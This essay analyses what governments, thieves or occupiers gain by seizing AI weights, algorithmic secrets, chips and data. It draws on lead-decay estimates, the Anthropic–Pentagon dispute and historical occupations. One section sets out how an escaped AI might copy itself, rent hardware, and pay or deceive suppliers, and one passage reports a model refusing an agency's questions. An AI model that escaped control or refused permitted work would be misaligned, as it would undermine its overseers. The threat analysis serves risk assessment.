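In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that a developer's "algorithmic secrets", the main technical breakthroughs behind the most capable models, would within a few years matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would do little for China, but that if China stole a model that could do AI research by itself, it could immediately use that model to develop better ones.

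He based his figure on the pace of research. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having ten times as much compute, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times as much. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default because they had stopped publishing their advances.

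The lead has turned out shorter than that. If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, the average that Just Security reports, then at Aschenbrenner's rate the missing methods are worth a factor of 10^(0.5 × 7/12), or about 2. This estimate is crude because the gap also reflects how many chips each side has. Aschenbrenner could also reply that the gap is short because the secrets have leaked, which he expected to happen within 12 to 24 months.

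Like Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Aschenbrenner thinks that many of these secrets could be explained in a short conversation. He adds that Chinese laboratories could offer $100 million to people who know them. Such knowledge isn't tacit in Collins's sense, though the listener would presumably have to be an expert too. If Aschenbrenner is right, a taker with good engineers might need only a few documents or one recruit, but if more of the skill is tacit, it would have to hire a whole team and let it practise.

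Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have measured how much a developer's own methods contribute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, with the equation

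ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The period term covers improvements that every developer shares, and the developer term covers whatever one company does consistently better than others. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, so a developer term of 0.79 has the same effect as using ten times as much compute.

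Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, and the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

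The percentage depends on how much each factor happened to vary, so it may not refute Aschenbrenner. The top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold, and no set of secrets could make a comparable difference. Someone who seizes AI assets may face a much smaller gap in compute. By Epoch AI's customs count, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so a recipe that made training ten times as efficient would more than make up the difference. Mertens and colleagues also estimate that the most efficient developers use compute about 61 times as well as small ones, which is within Aschenbrenner's range.

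Suppose the leader scores 80 per cent. The equation predicts that a taker using the same methods and a seventh of the compute would score 67 per cent. With a stolen recipe worth ten times as much compute, the taker would score 82 per cent and overtake the leader. The same recipe would raise the score of a taker with a thousandth of the leader's compute from 27 to 45 per cent, a larger gain that still leaves it far behind. Stolen methods could therefore be worth more to a large state than many extra chips, but they would not put a group with a few servers at the frontier.

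A thief probably couldn't take the whole developer effect, because it includes carefully selected data, stronger models used as teachers, and general engineering skill, as well as secrets in the narrow sense. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that range must reflect different aims, such as building a model for one specialised task. But the range also suggests that even people who know all of a company's secrets can't get its best results every time.

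Meta, xAI and DeepSeek started with very different amounts of compute. The table converts the study's published coefficients into multiples of compute, so a 2 means that a company gets the same score with half the compute. The second column compares each company with small developers across all 809 models. The third compares each company with Meta across the 61 largest models from major developers.

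| Developer | All models, compared with small developers | Large models, compared with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 |
| xAI | 13 | 52 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 7.4 |

The two columns differ on DeepSeek, which appears half as efficient as Meta across all models but seven times as efficient across the large ones. Both sets of estimates are imprecise. In the full sample, the figures for xAI and DeepSeek are statistically indistinguishable from those for small developers, and the large-model sample contains only a handful of models from each company. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on an outside website's estimates of compute.

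The large-model column fits the companies' histories better. Meta has long been one of the largest owners of AI chips, yet DeepSeek matched or beat its models with far fewer chips, perhaps with some help from the outputs of American models, so compute alone evidently did not keep Meta ahead. xAI was founded only in 2023 and had a competitive model within two years. It had little time to build up know-how, but its founders included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who seem to have brought the knowledge with them, as happened with the lasers.

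The figure of 52 for xAI is still hard to believe. The study counts the operations in a training run, not the chips a company owns, so a developer can look efficient while most of its hardware stands idle. ActuIA's report that xAI ran its chips at only 11 per cent utilisation suggests that the company was better at designing models than at operating a cluster. Anyone who seizes these assets needs both skills, and the amount of compute they can use depends on how well they operate the cluster.

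The study cannot settle Aschenbrenner's prediction, which concerned methods such as reinforcement learning that he expected to drive the next advances. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models, where such methods matter most, out of their main analysis because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten of these models back, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale, though scale still mattered most. A developer's own methods also mattered more on a mathematics test. Both results slightly support Aschenbrenner's prediction.

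### A government and its own AI company

A government that takes over a domestic AI company gets all its assets in working order, so the company's output then depends mainly on whether the staff cooperate. Governments that nationalised foreign oil companies had a similar problem, because they needed the engineers to cooperate.

How much a walkout damages a laboratory depends on how many people share each skill. Suppose the laboratory relies on 20 specialised skills, and half the staff resign at random. If three people have each skill, the chance that all three leave is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, and the chance of losing at least one of the 20 skills is 93 per cent. The chance of losing at least one skill falls to 27 per cent with six people for each skill, and to 0.5 per cent with twelve. Aschenbrenner guesses that dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough.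 If so, even a large walkout would leave somebody who understood it. But people don't resign at random. Colleagues who work closely together often have similar views and might leave together, which would make the losses worse.

The existing model would keep running with a reduced staff, so the government might not see the damage until its next model was late or worse than expected.

The closest recent case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model it already used. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the deadline for agreeing was Friday 27 February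 2026. Anthropic announced the day before that it would not change its position.

Press reports said that Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders. Using it would have tested whether a government can compel a company to supply a model on the government's terms. Instead, on the day of the deadline, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the designation put a $200 million contract at risk and that the authority behind it is normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

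The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August, when she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and upheld it on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court split two to one, and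 Anthropic was challenging the decision in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court's reasons bear on what someone gains by seizing a working model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government use, once it was installed. The court still found a risk in how Anthropic had trained the model. According to the evidence summarised in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved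 the refusals.

Even an owner with a running copy of a model may depend on its developer, because the developer's choices are built into the weights. Someone who seized the model could have their own engineers retrain it, but those engineers would not know how the original team had trained it and might damage its other abilities. In this case the developer's staff fixed the problem, but a thief or an occupier could not count on their help.

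The Anthropic dispute is some evidence that a government can find it hard to do without a model. According to Tech Policy Press, the Washington Post reported on 4 March, five days after the order to stop, that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after the designation. The dispute is not evidence about how people work under compulsion, because nobody ordered Anthropic's employees to do anything.

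### AI as a substitute for the missing experts

A taker without enough engineers might use AI agents instead. In July 2026, one engineer directed agents that ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. The port ran to 535,496 lines and would normally take a team of people many months, so a shortage of programmers is now a much smaller obstacle than it was when Collins or MacKenzie wrote.

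Porting suits AI agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. The agents can run both on the same input and look for differences. Moving a stolen model's code to unfamiliar chips is a similar task, if the theft included the original code and some record of correct output. Agents would be good at the tedious comparisons needed to find, for example, a faulty rounding step. This supports the claim in *AI 2027* that a stolen model could help install itself. But an engineer was in charge of the Bun port, and whoever took the model would need at least one person able to judge whether the agents' approach was working.

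Agents have done worse at research, where no earlier program supplies the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. The result still matches what the weapons designers said about their computer programs, which did the calculations but could not replace people who knew which answers to believe.

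AI developers publish much higher estimates of how much of their own research AI now does. But these are self-assessments, and they usually count tasks completed or code written, which is weak evidence of who chose the questions and rejected the bad answers. The developers' staff also include some of the best AI researchers in the world, so a taker that had lost its experts could not expect the same results from the same model.

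AI will probably replace missing experts better in some areas than in others. It should shorten the delay most in software, where agents can check their own work, and less in decisions about large training runs. It can help least in chip factories, where much of the work is physical and the companies that supply the machines own the most useful records. A taker needs a working model to get any of this help, but fairly good open-weight models are now available even to one that steals only chips.

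### AI systems that gain compute for themselves

An AI system that escaped its developer's control would have its own engineering skill, but it would depend on people for chips, power and repairs. It also can't legally own a server or sign a contract, so it would need a person or company to act for it, or would have to use somebody's machines without permission.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models in controlled settings on tasks related to copying themselves, and their success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But the success rate on separate tasks overstates the chance of completing a whole sequence. If an escape required five such tasks and the model succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in about 8 per cent of attempts (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 56 per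 cent, though a failed attempt might alert the developer, so the model might not get ten.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined in 2024 what such a system could do after escaping. It found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying on a large scale, since they might earn money and find ways to buy or rent hardware. That conclusion is plausible for a small population of agents. At 1.5 kW for each GPU, an eight-GPU server needs about 12 kW, or about $29 of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By the earlier estimate, one such server could run roughly 160 agents if it had enough memory. The server's power use and electricity cost are small enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary office building.

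A large population of copies would be much easier to find. Somebody would have to arrange the 150 MW connection for 100,000 GPUs, pay the bills and answer the grid operator's questions. The system could instead spread its copies across many small sites, but those sites would lack the fast links that large training runs need. It could keep working and earning money, but it would have trouble training a successor, and ordinary developers would overtake it.

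Some researchers ask whether AI systems could keep running and replace their own hardware without human help. Sceptics point out that no robots can yet run a chip factory and its supply chain. Others reply that an AI system doesn't need to replace people if it can pay them to do the work or deceive them into doing it, since most suppliers never ask who ultimately controls the company they sell to.

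Both points are reasonable, and they apply over different periods. If a system's servers failed at the 1 to 2.5 per cent a month used earlier for faults that need the vendor, half of them would still work after roughly two to six years without repairs. An AI system could therefore do a lot of work, or harm, long before it needed its own source of chips. It would still need somebody to keep the electricity on throughout, and if a utility company knows which building to disconnect, it can cut the power in an afternoon.

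## How quickly seized assets lose their value

How quickly a seized asset loses value depends on how fast it deteriorates and how fast the taker's alternatives improve. Even servers that run for years without repairs lose much of their value, because everybody else buys better ones. A copied model doesn't wear out, but in ten years the taker will probably have something better.

### How fast models improve

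The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, using the values that best predict the actual scores. A simple average would be misleading because tests differ in difficulty and many models have taken only some of them. The scale is set so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the rise sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Within each period, the rise has been nearly linear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the index's method, also found a linear rise, although the method uses no information about release dates or training compute.

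If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, a model frozen today will trail the best one by 14 points in twelve months. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months later. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

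Stealing a model also saves the cost of training an equivalent one, but this saving may shrink faster than the fourfold a year estimated for GPT-4-level models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score on an Artificial Analysis index fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average and 16-fold on the median. At constant chip prices, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million to match six months later at the median rate, or about $13 million at the average rate. These rates seem high and may partly reflect developers tuning their models to well-known tests.

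### Why estimates of the lead differ

The seven-week figure applies to a taker that can buy access to any commercial model. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. A taker that has only Chinese or open-weight models has to wait longer for an equivalent.

Estimates of how far one model trails another depend heavily on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, compares Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, with earlier American models. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and developers can train for such tasks directly.

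| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4, or 6 on a stricter definition |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese and American models, dozens of tests, 2026 (80,000 Hours) | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |

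The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, so a thief interested in hacking would gain a longer lead than the four-month average.

That average also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model could pass this test with only a 5 per cent chance of being ahead. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. Six or seven months therefore seems a better estimate of the lead than four, and even this may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and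 leading companies do not always release their best models.

Most published lags measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A taker needs to know how long its own models will take to match the stolen one, which is longer if its models improve more slowly than the leader's. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The projection used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch AI later put at 157.3, so the wait may be shorter. But Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, so anyone who stole it then would have had six more weeks of lead.

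Some comparisons measure the gap in scores rather than time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" and gives Anthropic's best model a lead of 2.7 per cent in March, Business Today (2026) reports. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise. The 8-point gap on the ECI, for example, is about 5 per cent of the leading score but represents half a year of progress.

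Chinese models would probably be further behind if they depended on compute alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's shortage of compute should put its models about 13 months behind, and another from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Together, these estimates would explain the observed gap of six and a half months, though outsiders still cannot measure how much distillation helps.

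### What a delay costs

As a simplification, suppose that a stolen model is L months ahead of the taker's own models, which improve by g points a month. If the taker leaves the stolen model unchanged, it is g × (L − t) points ahead after a delay of t months and has no lead after L months.

A taker that starts using the model after T months has an advantage of g × (L − T) points, which shrinks steadily to zero over the remaining L − T months. Plotted against time, this advantage forms a triangle, whose area is half its base times its height:

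advantage = g × (L − T)²/2

A point-month is one point of superiority held for one month. Immediate use would give g × L²/2 point-months, so the share left after a delay of T is (1 − T/L)².

If the lead is 6.5 months, a one-month delay leaves (5.5/6.5)², or 72 per cent, of the advantage of immediate use. A three-month delay leaves 29 per cent, even though more than half of the period remains, because the taker has missed the months when the lead was largest. The table gives the advantage of immediate use at 14 points a year and the share left after each delay.

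| Delay | Lead of 1.6 months | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 6.5 months | Lead of 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 point-months | 9.3 point-months | 25 point-months | 71 point-months |
| Half a month | 47% | 77% | 85% | 91% |
| 1 month | 14% | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| 3 months | None | 6% | 29% | 53% |
| 6 months | None | None | 1% | 21% |

A competent group that steals both weights and code might need about a month to get a familiar kind of model working well. With a 6.5-month lead, it would then keep most of the advantage. If it took five months because it had to reconstruct an unfamiliar architecture, it would keep 5 per cent. The formula applies to each copy of the model, so a group that can run only a tenth as many copies as the owner gets the advantage on a tenth as much work.

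The advantage from stealing a model grows with the square of its developer's lead over the laboratory that steals it, so protecting its outputs from distillation could make its weights more attractive to thieves. If American companies stopped distillation and the Chinese lag doubled from 6.5 to 13 months, a stolen model would give a Chinese laboratory four times the advantage.

### Uses that don't fit the formula

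The formula assumes a taker benefits a little every day, but some uses need only a brief lead. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, partner organisations were already using it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. A thief who had the same model in March could have found some of those flaws before the organisations did. Once the organisations had fixed them, the stolen copy would have been much less useful for this purpose, even if it was still the best model the thief had.

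For an aim like this, a delay matters only if it makes the taker miss the deadline. If the owners will fix a flaw in two months, a one-month delay has almost no effect on the taker, but a three-month delay defeats the aim entirely.

A seized model can sometimes be useful even if it is behind the best models. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

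The formula measures the taker's gain over its alternatives, not the harm it can do. A stolen model is still dangerous after an open-weight model catches up with it, but by then the thief could do the same damage with the open-weight model. For ordinary commercial work, an open-weight model may be an adequate substitute even before it catches up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue.

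A stolen model that speeds up the taker's own research gives it a lasting gain. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, China could have got close to that speedup by stealing Agent-1, but it waits and steals Agent-2 instead. With a lead of 6.5 months and a one-month delay, the taker has 5.5 months of ordinary research left before its own models catch up. With the speedup, it finishes that work in 3.7 months, provided it has the chips for the extra experiments. Its own models therefore reach the stolen model's level 1.8 months early, and it keeps that gain after it stops using the stolen model.

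If research goes s times as fast, the gain is (L − T) × (1 − 1/s) months. The gain falls linearly with the delay, T, whereas in the original formula it is proportional to (L − T)². A three-month delay therefore leaves 54 per cent of the gain instead of 29 per cent, so a laboratory has more reason than other takers to persist with a difficult installation.

### Updating a stolen model

After a model is stolen, its owner will usually keep improving the original. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress in AI now comes after a model's release. Companies give the model more reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, or let it spend longer on each answer.

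DeepSeek's V3 series shows how much a developer can add to an existing model. V3 scored 133 on the ECI in December 2024. V3.2, which DeepSeek built on the same foundation, scored 146 a year later, roughly matching the frontier's rate of improvement. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴, only 27 per cent more. A cluster of 1,000 H100-class chips could do the additional training in about 26 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The 26-day figure excludes failed experiments, and DeepSeek may also have benefited from American models' outputs.

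A taker with a modest cluster could therefore have enough computing power to update a stolen model, but updating takes more memory than running it. For every weight, the chips also have to store the latest correction and running averages of past corrections, often at high precision. A common setup uses 16 bytes per weight. For the 1.05 trillion weights of Mistral Large 4, that comes to 16,800 GB, which requires at least 120 H200 chips. Eight can just about run the model. Engineers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. This takes far fewer chips but works better for teaching a narrow task than for large improvements.

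The taker also needs training code, which an inference server would not normally hold. The server may hold only a compressed copy of the weights, which is a worse starting point for further training. In a mixture-of-experts model, careless training can leave most of the sub-networks nearly unused. Training on new material can also damage the model's existing abilities, and a taker without the developer's tests may not notice.

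If the model only lacks knowledge of recent events, adding a search tool is much cheaper than retraining. A laboratory with good models of its own might not update the stolen model at all, but use it as a teacher for its next one, working with training code and methods that its staff already understand. Just Security similarly argues that the benefit of distillation depends partly on how well a laboratory can fit the outputs into its own training process.

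### Data that goes stale

A stolen archive of mathematics textbooks will be as accurate in five years as it is now, but software instructions may be wrong after the software's next release. User records lose value as the product and its customers change.

Even accurate data covers a shrinking share of what a developer needs. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a dataset just large enough for a model of a given size would be about a third of the usual amount after one year and a tenth after two. The old text would still be useful, but whoever seized it would have to find the rest elsewhere.

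Reinforcement-learning tasks become useless once a model can nearly always solve them, because there are almost no failures left to learn from. If a model succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of even one failure in 64 attempts is 6 per cent. Tasks can become too easy quickly. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Seized tasks that are hard enough for today's models may be too easy for those the taker trains next year.

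### Chips that fail or become outdated

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* how much a delayed opening would cost a data centre's lawful owner. Their financial model, built for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers a new 100-megawatt American site, about a third the size of Colossus 1. Opening three months late would cost the owner $178 million, and opening a year late would cost $543 million, or about 5.5 per cent of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion. They warn that many of their assumptions are open to dispute and that the trends are more reliable than any one figure.

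A taker that leaves captured chips idle for a year would lose considerably more of their value than an owner whose project runs late. The owner has usually not yet received the chips, so they are still new when the site opens, but captured chips age while the taker repairs the power supply.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the site's revenue at nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and think it could fall to tens of millions a month before the owner replaces the chips, after an assumed four years. If monthly revenue starts at $200 million and halves every two years, the chips earn about $5.2 billion over the four years. About $2 billion of that, or 39 per cent, comes in the first year, and a taker that needs that year to restart the site would lose it.

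Four years is an assumption, and the true figure could be shorter or longer. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two, which may push down the price of older ones. But demand for compute is high enough to keep old chips in use. Colossus 1 includes H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and Anthropic's original lease runs until May 2029. If the lease lasts that long, some of those chips could still be earning money seven years after the design came out.

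A fixed stock of chips loses its share of the world's compute much faster than it breaks down. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. A taker that seized a tenth of the world's compute and acquired no more would hold 3 per cent of it a year later and less than 1 per cent after two years. If it also lost between 11 and 26 per cent of its servers in the first year because the vendor did not repair them, its share would fall to between 2.3 and 2.7 per cent instead of 3.

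The falling share matters most to a taker that wants to train models as good as its rivals'. A state that uses its chips to run a surveillance system needs a certain amount of computing each day, however much anybody else has, so the chips stay useful until they break. Export controls would also lengthen the chips' useful life. An American company replaces old chips when newer ones do the same work more cheaply, but a state that can't buy newer ones would keep the old ones running as long as it could find parts.

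## Historical cases of occupied industries and nationalised companies

Armies and governments have taken over enough mines, factories and oil companies for historians to estimate what they gained. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examined five occupations: Germany's of Belgium in the First World War, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, the Nazi occupation of western Europe, and the Soviet empire in eastern Europe. He concluded that invaders can make an industrial society work for them if they are ruthless enough to repress opposition.

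### Coercion and the quagmire

The opposing "quagmire" view holds that occupying a modern nation costs the conqueror more than it yields. The people strike, sabotage machines and work slowly, and the occupier has to pay troops to put down uprisings. On this view, advanced countries should be the least profitable to occupy, because their people are more nationalistic and better organised.

Liberman thinks development makes people easier to coerce. Farmers who refuse to work for an occupier can still feed themselves, but city workers have to work or starve. Good transport and communications also help police punish resisters. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had argued that a modern economy needs personal computers, photocopiers and foreign publications, which an occupier would have to ban because they also spread subversive ideas. Liberman replied that bar codes, video cameras and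 computerised records help state surveillance more than they help rebels. Brooks, who disagrees with much of the book, finds this reply persuasive.

Liberman argues that conquest can still be unprofitable. The occupier may not be harsh enough, which is how he explains the poor results in Belgium during the First World War and in the early months of the Ruhr occupation. It may put strategic aims ahead of income, or lose control before its investments in local industry pay off. The country may also be too poor to have much worth taking.

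In a sceptical review, *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. These places had little of the industry that Liberman's argument requires, so they don't refute it, but they are a reminder that it covers only a minority of wars.

Liberman considers it conservative to estimate that, under the right conditions, a vassal is worth half as much economically as a committed ally, which is a cumulativity of at least 50 per cent.

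### Occupied France

The occupation of France is the best case for checking this estimate, because Germany took most of what it wanted as money. After the armistice of June 1940, it charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the actual cost. It also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least 50 per cent and made French goods cheap for German buyers. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) quotes a French finance official who later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French.

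Germany left the French government, based in Vichy, to decide how to raise the money. Taxes covered 30 per cent of it, borrowing 36 per cent and newly created money 34 per cent. The table gives the payments for each year, though Germany occupied France for only part of 1940 and 1944.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | French output (billion francs) | Payments as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
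| 1940 | 81.6 | 419 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 392 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 424 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 493 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 739 | 27.9% |

These payments add up to about 862 billion francs. Occhino and colleagues also give an inflation-adjusted total of 479 billion, which equals 111 per cent of French output in 1939, the last year before the defeat.

The 273.6 billion francs that France paid in 1943 were equivalent to 55.5 per cent of its recorded output that year. The whole 479 billion would be 97 per cent. These figures are easy to confuse in Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, a summary of the published version of the study, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay* (2008), because it gives the 479 billion and then describes the payments as equivalent to 55.5 per cent of French output in 1943.

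Both figures are probably too high. Recorded output leaves out the black market, which was substantial. If unrecorded production added a quarter to French output in 1943, the payments would fall from 55.5 to 44 per cent of the total. The 479 billion was adjusted for inflation using official prices, which probably rose more slowly than the prices people paid.

On the other hand, the payments don't include everything that Germany took. The historian Alan Milward estimated that it seized another 154 billion francs' worth of goods (at 1938 prices) without compensation, a third of it military equipment and most of it taken in 1940. Germany also bought French exports on credit and owed France nearly 119 billion francs for them by the end of 1943. It conscripted 649,000 French civilians to work in its factories, and they and the prisoners of war together made up about a tenth of the French labour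 force, according to Wilson Quarterly.

Liberman's estimate looks reasonable for France. In 1941 and 1942, Germany received about 37 per cent of recorded French output. An ally of the same size would have had to devote more than 74 per cent of its output to the war to contribute over twice as much. If unrecorded production again added a quarter to recorded output, the threshold falls to 59 per cent, which a fully mobilised country might manage. For 1943, the threshold is 89 per cent even with this allowance.

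Milward estimated that, over the whole war, revenue from all the occupied countries equalled 40 per cent of what Germany raised from its own taxes. He estimated that 42 per cent of this revenue came from France, which means that France alone provided the equivalent of about 17 per cent of German tax revenue. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, cite an estimate that funds from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs.

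Germany got all this with a very small staff. Until the Allies threatened to invade in 1943, fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers, many of them over-age or unfit, administered all of France. That was enough because French officials continued to run the country. Vichy's leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and hoped for a better position in a Europe that Germany would dominate. Occhino and colleagues think the payments were probably the most that a conqueror can extract from a state it leaves intact.

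Even so, the French economy shrank. Liberman attributes this to a shortage of raw materials rather than to resistance, and Germany caused much of that shortage. Wilson Quarterly reports that Germany commandeered 92 per cent of France's oil and cut off 40 per cent of its coal. French factories had their workers, managers and machines, but they could not run at full capacity without enough fuel.

Germany exploited some occupied countries more thoroughly than others. According to Scherner and White, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. They attribute such differences among the advanced economies to politics. They also report that Germany mobilised resources more thoroughly in developed countries than in poor ones, which supports Liberman against the quagmire view.

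### The Ruhr and eastern Germany

Germany itself had paid far less after losing the First World War. It was supposed to pay the Allies 50 billion marks between 1923 and 1931, and Wilson Quarterly wrongly states that it did. Occhino and colleagues explain that Germany defaulted and borrowed more from abroad than it ever paid in reparations.

In January 1923 France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, to collect coal and timber after Germany had fallen behind on its deliveries. The German government told miners, railway workers and officials not to cooperate, and paid them to stay idle. For months the occupiers got less coal than Germany had been delivering before. They brought in their own railway staff, expelled German officials and cut the Ruhr off from the rest of Germany.

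The German government had to print money to pay the strikers, which made already severe inflation catastrophic. It called off the strikes in September 1923, and the Ruhr's mine owners then agreed to deliver coal to the occupiers.

Liberman attributes the failure of the first phase to a lack of ruthlessness. That is probably part of the explanation, but who paid the workers seems at least as important. In the Ruhr, a government outside the occupied area paid people to refuse to work, and their resistance ended when it could no longer afford to pay them. In France, the government that paid the officials and the police had decided to cooperate. An occupier therefore takes a risk by leaving the local administration intact, because it can organise either cooperation or a strike.

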